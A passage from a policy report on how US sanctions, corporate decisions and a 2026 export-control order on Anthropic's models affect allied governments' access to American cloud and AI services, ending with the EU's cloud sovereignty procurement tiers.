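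Before German ministries rely on the service, they could ask Delos to disconnect it from every outside network, turn off all the servers and start them again. If the model does not run again, someone outside Germany can cut off access to it.

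## Accounts cut off because of sanctions

In 2025 two Microsoft customers lost access to its services after governments sanctioned them. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) lost his email account after the United States sanctioned him, and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost its email and access to some of its data after the European Union sanctioned it. Microsoft had promised that April to contest orders to stop its cloud services in Europe, and the two incidents are a good test of how much that promise covers.

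### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States never joined it. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions on court officials. The Treasury put the prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list a week later, according to JURIST's *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025).

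The Associated Press first reported the loss of the email account on 15 May. Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, reported that Khan had lost his email and that his bank accounts were frozen. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled the address and Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Africanews (2025), which carried the same report, adds that contractors and charities had cut back their work for the court because they feared becoming targets.

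On 28 May Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Both statements can be true because Microsoft's customer was the court, which kept its service while one user lost his account.

The statement did not make clear who had disconnected Khan, and accounts of Microsoft's position have varied:

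- **The court moved the account:** Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays a report that Microsoft said the ICC itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.
- **Microsoft suspended it after consultation:** Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times in June that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court. Microsoft also told them it had since changed its policies.
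- **The court decided:** In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the decision was the ICC's, "not Microsoft's", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

The Register reported that Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct Milward's evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy" (listed as Ground News, *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*). The correction makes it likely that Microsoft disconnected the account itself after talking to the court. Nobody disputes that Khan lost the account because of the sanctions, but it is still unclear whether the court agreed to the disconnection or was only told about it.

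Allied governments had no independent way to find out. In June 2025, a British MP asked what the incident meant for the government's use of Microsoft products. Ministers replied that it would be inappropriate to comment because Microsoft had "strongly denied" the reports (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025).

It is also uncertain whether the law required Microsoft to act. US sanctions forbid services "for the benefit of" a listed person, which could include an account that the court paid for and Khan used. The underlying statute exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value. That exemption probably does not cover a paid work account, though a lawyer could have argued that it does. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft, the court and the US government had discussed the matter, but did not mention a lawsuit or an application for a licence.

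### From individual judges to the whole court

The Treasury sanctioned four ICC judges on 5 June 2025. On the same day its sanctions office, OFAC, issued licences for legal services and emergency medical care, listed in *Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations*. Without these licences, the ban would have covered those services too. The Treasury sanctioned more people in August and December, and OFAC's *General License No. 9* and *General License No. 11* gave companies 30 days each time to end their dealings with them. In August 2026 the Treasury added the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane, and by October the United States had sanctioned 17 people under the order, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026).

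The restrictions extend to judges' private lives. *Microsoft allegedly shared Dutch regulators' emails with US House*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, mentions a Slovenian judge who lost access to Apple, Amazon and travel-booking services. An aggregator is a weak source, but the claim is plausible because the ban also covers services unrelated to the court.

The ICC decided to reduce its dependence on American software. The forum post *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* cites a report in Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, that the court would replace the Microsoft programs on its workstations with openDesk, a German package of open-source office software. Nobody can revoke the court's right to run open-source software it already has. But it still needs machines to run the software and people to maintain it, and US sanctions can also deter European companies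 from supplying them.

In September 2026 the Dutch company ProcoliX, which provides cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). The United States was preparing sanctions on the court itself but had not yet imposed them. The 2025 executive order lets the US government sanction anyone, anywhere, who gives a listed person material or technological support. A small provider might not survive losing its American software and access to dollar payments, so ProcoliX had reason to leave early. A locally owned operator such as Delos Cloud would face the same threat if the United States sanctioned one of its customers.

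On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate", quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The Treasury issued four licences that day. One allows companies to continue activities needed to maintain the court's operations, but only for 180 days, until early April 2027. Another covers telecommunications and business software, and the other two concern pensions and detainees.

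News reports disagree about whether American companies can still provide the court's software and services. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, reported that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and gave them six months to end their business with it. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish news report from November, says the sanctions block Microsoft's services. But according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Dutch newspaper found that the software licence lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. Although Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, the Treasury's notice, OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), confirms that the licence exists. The court can therefore probably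 keep using most of its Microsoft software legally for now.

It can do so only as long as Washington allows, because the Treasury can withdraw a general licence at any time. The State Department said the 180 days were meant to give the court's member countries time to show progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua. The members include Japan and most of NATO. Rubio also said the United States expected its allies to join the action against the court (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The licence is therefore also a way to put pressure on allies.

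Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain jointly objected to the sanctions. The EU could add the sanctions to its blocking statute, a step the Dutch foreign minister has called the "nuclear option". Doing so earlier might have kept ProcoliX from leaving.

Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *The US administration may see the ICC as an institutional pilot* (Anderson, 2026), suggests that Washington may be using the ICC as a trial run. He is speculating about motives, but the sanctions did expand from one official to the whole institution in 20 months.

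### Nayara Energy

Nayara's refinery at Vadinar, on India's west coast, can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The company has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, which was the main reason the EU sanctioned the company on 18 July 2025 (WorldECR, 2025).

Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that employees lost Outlook and Teams, and that Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary email. But the data was harder to replace, and PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes a statement in which Nayara complained that Microsoft was restricting access to the company's own data and to products it had fully paid for.

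The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the suspension to Monday 28 July. The suspension probably came a few days earlier, because by that Monday Nayara had already prepared a petition and the Delhi High Court had ordered Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing, and Nayara withdrew its case the same day.

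Nayara said Microsoft had acted "solely" on its "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Microsoft explained little in public. When it restored the services, it said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU, according to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

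Nayara had a reasonable case. EU sanctions bind companies formed under EU law and business done at least partly in the EU, but Nayara was buying its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. Microsoft's caution was also understandable, because using its European staff, subsidiaries or data centres to serve Nayara might have broken EU law. However, Microsoft resumed service while the sanctions were still in force, which suggests either that the law had never clearly required the suspension or that European officials had reassured the company.

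The court did not settle the question. Nayara presented the outcome as a victory, but *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reported that the judge only allowed the company to withdraw its petition and return to court if the problem recurred. The timing suggests the lawsuit helped, though the talks with the EU may have mattered as much.

The practical damage seems to have been limited. Nayara had to cut back its refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. After Microsoft restored the services, Nayara said its business had continued without disruption.

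An American company cut off an Indian customer because of European law, without any US order. An ally that relied on an American AGI project would therefore need to know which other governments' sanctions the operator would obey, especially if several governments sponsored the project.

### A cut-off that Microsoft chose

Providers can also withdraw a service when no government has imposed sanctions. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Israel's defence ministry used. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its review had found evidence supporting parts of that report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

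Microsoft said it had examined only its own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and not the ministry's content. It disabled particular subscriptions and left others running. Microsoft may have had good reasons, but the defence ministry of a close American ally lost AI services because a company thought the ministry had broken its terms of use. A promise to contest government orders does not cover a decision the company makes itself.

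### What Microsoft's pledge would have changed

Microsoft's pledge covers orders from "any government anywhere in the world" (Fortune, 2025), but it would probably not have helped Khan. Sanctions are a general ban on dealing with a person, so Microsoft could disconnect one user and still say that nobody had ordered it to stop its cloud operations in Europe. In February 2026 Milward described a broader commitment to defend "Government customers" in American courts, but an international court is not clearly one. The October 2026 sanctions, which cover a whole institution in The Hague, are closer to what the pledge describes, but so far the Treasury's licence has protected the court's software without Microsoft having to sue.

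Nayara fell outside the pledge because it is a private company in India. The pledge might not have helped even if it had covered Nayara, because Microsoft seems to have treated the EU sanctions as rules to follow before discussing them. A promise to litigate has no effect if the provider's lawyers decide there is nothing to contest.

A lawsuit also does little for a customer who has no service while the case continues. When the United States sanctioned the court in October 2026, three of its judges were already suing to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The restrictions still applied to the judges. Even if they win, Khan will have spent many months without the account.

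A more useful promise would be to keep serving the customer while the law is unclear, and to apply for a licence before stopping. That would have covered Nayara's situation and perhaps Khan's. It would not help if US law clearly banned the service and no licence was granted.

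## The June 2026 order that withdrew two AI models from foreigners

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, whereas the sanctions on the International Criminal Court and Nayara had targeted particular people and institutions. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later.

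### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on sale to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the company's strongest models for cyber defence. AWS (2026) began selling Fable 5 the same day and listed "regional data residency" among the features.

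Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Washington time. It required the company to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Under these rules, a German ministry and a German engineer working at Anthropic on a temporary visa are both foreign persons.

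Anthropic announced that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A payment card may show where a customer lives but not their nationality, and one business account can serve thousands of employees. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers could switch to a weaker one the same night.

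Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.
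- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Reports of how long this took range from two and a half weeks to three. S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal, which fits the 26 June letter better than the 30 June letter. Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

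Some foreign customers may have waited a little longer. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, tested Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock service on 1 July. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model answered through AWS's American data centres, but requests through the worldwide routing system failed, including one from Tokyo. The company could not identify the cause.

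### Two accounts of the cause

The dispute began after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was and how the company responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He called the export controls a last resort and said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global, he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had first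 raised the matter with the White House.

Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that less capable models, including a competitor's, could produce the same results. It still held that view at the end of the month. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

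Anthropic's account is easier to check, because outside researchers can run the same tests on older models, while the government has published no evidence. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to understate the problem, and it did find something to fix. Politics may also have influenced the order. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February over whether the company was a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

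Allied governments could not judge between the two accounts in June. Lutnick's letter did not describe the security concern, and Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Kessler also confirmed that the order did not go through the interdepartmental review that ordinary licence applications get. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore did not have to approve an order that cut all of them off.

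### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which can require a licence for exports and similar transfers. But Anthropic's customers never receive the model, whose weights stay on the provider's machines. When a user in Berlin sends a question over the internet, the model answers it in a data centre and only the answer comes back.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the "deemed export" rule applies only if a company releases the technology to them, typically by handing over something like source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Commerce has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

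Commerce could reply that a determined user can learn a great deal about a model by questioning it. In distillation, a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is difficult but possible. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version a computer runs as an export, so the possibility of distillation should not make ordinary use of a model an export either.

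The government might have a better argument about some of the models' answers. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which Rozenshtein suggests could cover an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool. But that argument would justify restricting certain answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. If the German economics ministry asked Fable 5 to summarise a tariff proposal, for example, the summary would contain no such information.

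Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence work by a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to everyone. Harvard Law Review suggests another defence for Anthropic, an exemption for software already in wide circulation. That defence seems weaker because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 but never distributed the model itself.

The law is much clearer about the weights. Rozenshtein calls them the best fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put certain model weights on the list of controlled items, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Commerce can still require a licence for an unlisted item by individual letter.

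On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to remote use by passing the Remote Access Security Act. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the bureau did not consider cloud services to be exports, so a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one over the internet. The bill would let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled technology and punish violations.

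The vote is evidence, though not proof, that existing law does not cover remote use. Congress would have little reason to grant Commerce a power it already had, but legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which announced the Senate version, criticizes the current statute only for not "explicitly" addressing remote access.

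In late June 2026 the House bill was before the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's supporters want to stop adversaries, but it defines remote access in terms of "foreign persons", which includes allies. If the Senate passed it in that form, Commerce could repeat the June order on a much firmer legal basis.

The Treasury could also try to use sanctions, which already cover certain cloud services for Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review, sanctions would be an even weaker basis for a ban on all foreigners, partly because the sanctions statute protects the free exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The company Legion Legaltech made that argument when it challenged the June order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case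 much less urgent.

Customers lost access to the models despite legal doubts about the order. Anthropic thought the order unjustified but complied within hours of receiving it. A congressional letter of 18 June questioned this new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), but by then customers had been without the models for most of a week.

### What a sovereign deployment would have changed

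Suppose the German economics ministry had been using Fable 5 that week to prepare for trade talks with Washington. If the model ran in an American data centre, the ministry would have lost access by Saturday morning. The order would not have affected the ministry's files, so officials could have continued the work with an older model.

Using a European data centre run by AWS would not have preserved access to Fable 5. AWS News Feed (2026), an independent summary of the company's announcements, listed the model in Stockholm as well as Virginia at launch. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the notice AWS posted after the order, which said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, but Anthropic's request was enough for AWS to turn the model off in Europe too.

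European customers also have a weaker data residency promise for Fable 5 than the launch announcement suggested. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, customers in Frankfurt, Stockholm, Paris and London could reach the model only through worldwide routing as of November 2026. This option may process a request anywhere in the world, so AWS recommends it for customers with no residency requirements. Customers in the United States can keep their requests within the country. Besides having no protection against the order, the ministry would have had no assurance that its questions stayed in Europe.

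If Amazon's separate European cloud in Brandenburg had been running Fable 5, Anthropic would still have asked Amazon to withdraw the model. The cloud's German directors would have had little legal reason to refuse.

Amazon's staffing rules could even have made matters worse. The order left Anthropic's American employees free to work on the models, but Amazon is moving towards employing only EU citizens to operate the Brandenburg cloud, in order to reassure European customers. Nearly all of these employees would count as foreign persons, so an order based on nationality would bar them from working on the models.

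A separate cloud for Europeans might also have prolonged the ban. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, American companies lost the models too. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. If every foreign customer had been in a separate cloud, Commerce could have cut them off without affecting American customers, and it would have had less reason to end the ban quickly.

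Probably only a copy run by a local operator, such as Delos Cloud in Germany, would have kept working. If Delos already had the weights and could start the model without a key from Anthropic, the ministry could have used Fable 5 throughout the 18 days. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence for new transfers but did not order anyone to delete copies they had already received.

Delos would still have faced restrictions if Commerce had sent it a similar letter. The June letter covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports from the United States, so Delos might have needed an American licence to pass the weights to Bleu in France, or even to another company in Germany. Under the rules on "deemed re-exports", showing the weights to a Polish engineer in Berlin could count as sending them to Poland.

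A local copy would also have been harder to keep safe. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness with a new filter, but it might have needed a licence to send the filter to Germany, and the ministry would have been running the old version until it arrived. Anthropic requires customers' Fable 5 data to be kept for 30 days so it can look for misuse, and AWS customers had to agree to this before using the model. Anthropic could not monitor the model if the ministry ran it offline.

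The US government would therefore have had good reason to stop the copy from leaving the country. Its stated worry was that users could get around the safeguards, and someone who holds the weights can run the model without the provider's filters. Commerce's legal case would also be strongest here, because sending weights to Germany is an export on any reading of the rules. An ally would need to get the weights before a dispute began, and that would require a licence, or at least for the US not to object.

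### What the allies asked for at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still off. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had already called the episode a warning about overreliance on certain models. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong so far, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". On 16 June, Fortune (2026) also quoted Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, as saying that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset".

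G7 leaders discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the plan was meant to help G7 countries strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Much of the discussion took place with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

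A source told The Nightly that the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved Germany as a country, the German economics ministry might have access along with hospitals and banks, whereas approving companies one by one could admit a German car maker and leave out the German government.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that letting European citizens and companies safely use the best models is in the interest of both Europe and the United States. Her reason was that the two use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems (The National, 2026). This argument is sensible for cyber defence, since an attack on a European bank can quickly affect American ones. It is less persuasive for work such as preparing trade talks, where the two sides' interests conflict.

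Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron of France also met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei could not legally grant access that Lutnick had forbidden.

The White House replied politely but made no commitments. An official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would keep working on the security concerns about Anthropic's model. Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress on access, according to Euronext. In their joint statement that day, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders were still working out the "trusted partners" plan, according to techpartner.news'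 *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

The allies got Fable 5 back two weeks later. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick based his decision to lift the controls on commitments Anthropic had made to the US government. The company agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Germany's access therefore depends partly on an agreement it is not a party to.

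### Who decides on access now

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to control who could use its most dangerous models. The project's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and after 12 June Anthropic needed the government's permission to supply them. The annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed the organisations that could have Mythos 5, and he could change the list "at any time". A French engineer at an American company on the list could use the model again, but France's own cybersecurity agency could use it only if the agency was also on the list.

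Foreign partners did not regain access immediately when the legal ban ended. As of 30 June, after Commerce had lifted the controls, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over access for other American and foreign partners. An update the next day said that access to both models was back, but not whether this included the foreign partners.

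The order also made no exemption for an ally that had helped make the models safe. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the British government lost access along with everyone else three days after the release.

The US government had begun to build a more regular system ten days before the order. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with AI and cybersecurity. Under it, the government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models for 30 days before these go to "other trusted partners" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Here the term covers organisations that receive a model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and not the allied countries that used the same phrase at Evian.

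Under the executive order, agencies use classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities are strong enough for the rules to apply. Federal officials help developers choose trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing system.

The action against Anthropic made refusal much riskier. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict the spread of their models if they bypass the executive order's process. Two think tanks concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice, the left-leaning Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

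OpenAI's next release supports their view. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the government asked it not to. Instead, OpenAI introduced the model that day to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The Foundation for American Innovation understood that the group consisted only of American companies. The administration approved a broad release about twelve days later, according to an 8 July news report cited by the Center for American Progress.

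An ally would find this kind of delay harder to contest than the ban on Anthropic's models. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no published order for a court to review. A promise like Microsoft's, to fight any order to stop a service, would not cover a model the customer had never received. The twelve-day delay did little harm, but AI is progressing so fast that a delay of a few months could leave the ally with a much weaker model than its American counterparts had.

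The executive order also required officials to write a detailed framework for these early reviews. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but has not published it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, was still asking on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any "trusted partners" agreement the G7 countries had reached by then had not publicly settled that question. A German ministry negotiating with an American developer therefore cannot tell from public documents whether the developer would be free to keep a promise of early access.

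## European procurement rules that set minimum terms

The European Commission has twice set out terms for buying cloud services. In October 2025 it published the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which scores bids in a tender to supply the EU's institutions. In June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would bind public bodies throughout the EU. Because a buyer wrote these terms, they are more direct evidence of what allied governments would demand from an American supplier than the promises Microsoft and Amazon wrote into their own contracts. But the Commission also wants European companies to grow, and some of the terms reflect that aim more than fear of the US government.

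### How the Commission scores a bid

Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), assessors judge a bid on eight objectives, which range from the provider's ownership to its energy use. For each objective they give the bid a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- **SEAL-0:** Foreign companies control the service, and only foreign law governs it.
- **SEAL-1:** EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce.
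- **SEAL-2:** EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends on foreign suppliers in important ways.
- **SEAL-3:** Foreign companies have only marginal control.
- **SEAL-4:** The EU has complete control, and the service has no critical foreign dependencies.

A bid's overall level is the lowest of its levels on the eight objectives, according to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*. The buyer rejects any bid below a minimum level, which the Commission set at SEAL-2 for its own tender. Each remaining bid gets a score out of 100, which counts towards its mark for quality. To calculate the score, assessors divide the bid's points on each objective by the maximum available, multiply by the objective's weight and add up the eight results.

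Take an invented bidder, Rheinwolke, a German-owned company that runs American cloud software in German data centres:

| Objective | Weight | Share of points won | Contribution to score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (who owns and directs the provider) | 15 | 80% | 12 | SEAL-3 |
| Legal (exposure to foreign law) | 10 | 70% | 7 | SEAL-2 |
| Data and AI (who holds the keys and develops the models) | 10 | 60% | 6 | SEAL-2 |
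| Operational (whether EU staff can run the service alone) | 15 | 60% | 9 | SEAL-2 |
| Supply chain (origin of hardware and software) | 20 | 30% | 6 | SEAL-2 |
| Technology (open standards and source code) | 15 | 40% | 6 | SEAL-2 |
| Security and compliance | 10 | 80% | 8 | SEAL-3 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5 | 80% | 4 | SEAL-4 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **58** | **SEAL-2** |

Rheinwolke passes with a score of 58. If assessors had rated it SEAL-1 for legal exposure, the Commission would have rejected it regardless of its scores on the other criteria.

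Above the minimum, a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Rheinwolke could gain one point by raising its environmental result from 80% to 100% or its legal result from 70% to 80%, so a greener data centre could offset some exposure to American law. The Commission gives legal exposure a weight of only 10 because its tender already contained other legal safeguards. A government that copied the weights without those safeguards would give too little weight to the risk from the CLOUD Act.

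The minimum level, SEAL-2, is modest. The service must keep running if its foreign supplier withdraws, but it can lose updates and security fixes and have limited exposure to export controls. S3NS or Delos would be in roughly that position after a cut-off order. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity and full insulation from non-EU law.

The guidance also requires AI designed in the EU for SEAL-3. A service built around Claude or GPT would therefore probably stay at SEAL-2, even if the model's weights were stored in Germany. The Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is unrealistic for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware, and it suggests relaxing the requirements for that level.

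A consortium using S3NS won one of the Commission's contracts in April 2026, so it must have reached at least SEAL-2. It probably could not have reached SEAL-3 with Google's software alone, because most services at that level must be designed in the EU. The Commission was therefore willing to rely on American technology for some of its own work, as long as a European company owned and ran the service.

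### The four tiers of the Cloud and AI Development Act

The Act would sort cloud services into four tiers, called Union assurance levels. There is no score, and a provider must meet every condition of its tier. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain the conditions, of which these matter most to an American supplier:

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Protection from foreign governments | Foreign software |
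|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Data stays in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise | Allowed |
| 2 | Allowed | A foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption of the service and forced compliance with foreign sanctions | Allowed, with code audits, blocks on remote tampering and a plan for replacing it |
| 3 | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country | Same as Level 2 for providers from approved countries | Same as Level 2 |
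| 4 | Barred | No exception for approved countries | Allowed only if no foreign company controls its development |

Providers can certify themselves for Level 1. For the higher levels, they need a yearly review and an independent auditor, whom they choose and pay. Staff must work in the EU at Level 2 and be EU citizens at Levels 3 and 4. From Level 2 upwards, nobody may use data from the service to train a foreign company's AI. Without such a rule, an ally's questions to an American AGI system could help improve a model the ally does not control.

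The conditions do not cover hardware at any level, so a Level 4 cloud could run on Nvidia chips. This makes Level 4 easier to reach than SEAL-4, but the provider would still need the US government to permit, or at least tolerate, its purchases of new chips.

A country needs to meet six conditions before the Commission can approve it for Level 3. Under the European Commission's proposal, its privacy law must satisfy the EU, its demands for non-personal data must not conflict with EU rules, and it must open its cloud market and public contracts to European companies. It must also have no measures that:

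- compel a provider to disrupt its service or to enforce sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law;
- impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

The United States fails the first of these two conditions, because its sanctions can force an American company to stop serving a European customer. The order against Anthropic, issued nine days after the Commission published the proposal, shows that it also fails the second. Microsoft and Amazon cannot fix this with better promises, because the conditions concern a country's laws rather than a company's conduct.

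Read literally, the conditions might exclude other allies too. Britain and Japan have their own sanctions laws, which do not always match the EU's. The Commission discussed its plans with both countries and with Switzerland before publishing the proposal, so it may intend to read the conditions more generously for them.

### Which public work would need which tier

Most public bodies would need only a Level 1 service. Within a year of the Act taking effect, each member state would have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as energy, health, defence, border control and justice, and assign each one to Level 2, 3 or 4. The most critical work, including defence, is supposed to get the highest level. The Commission could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level.

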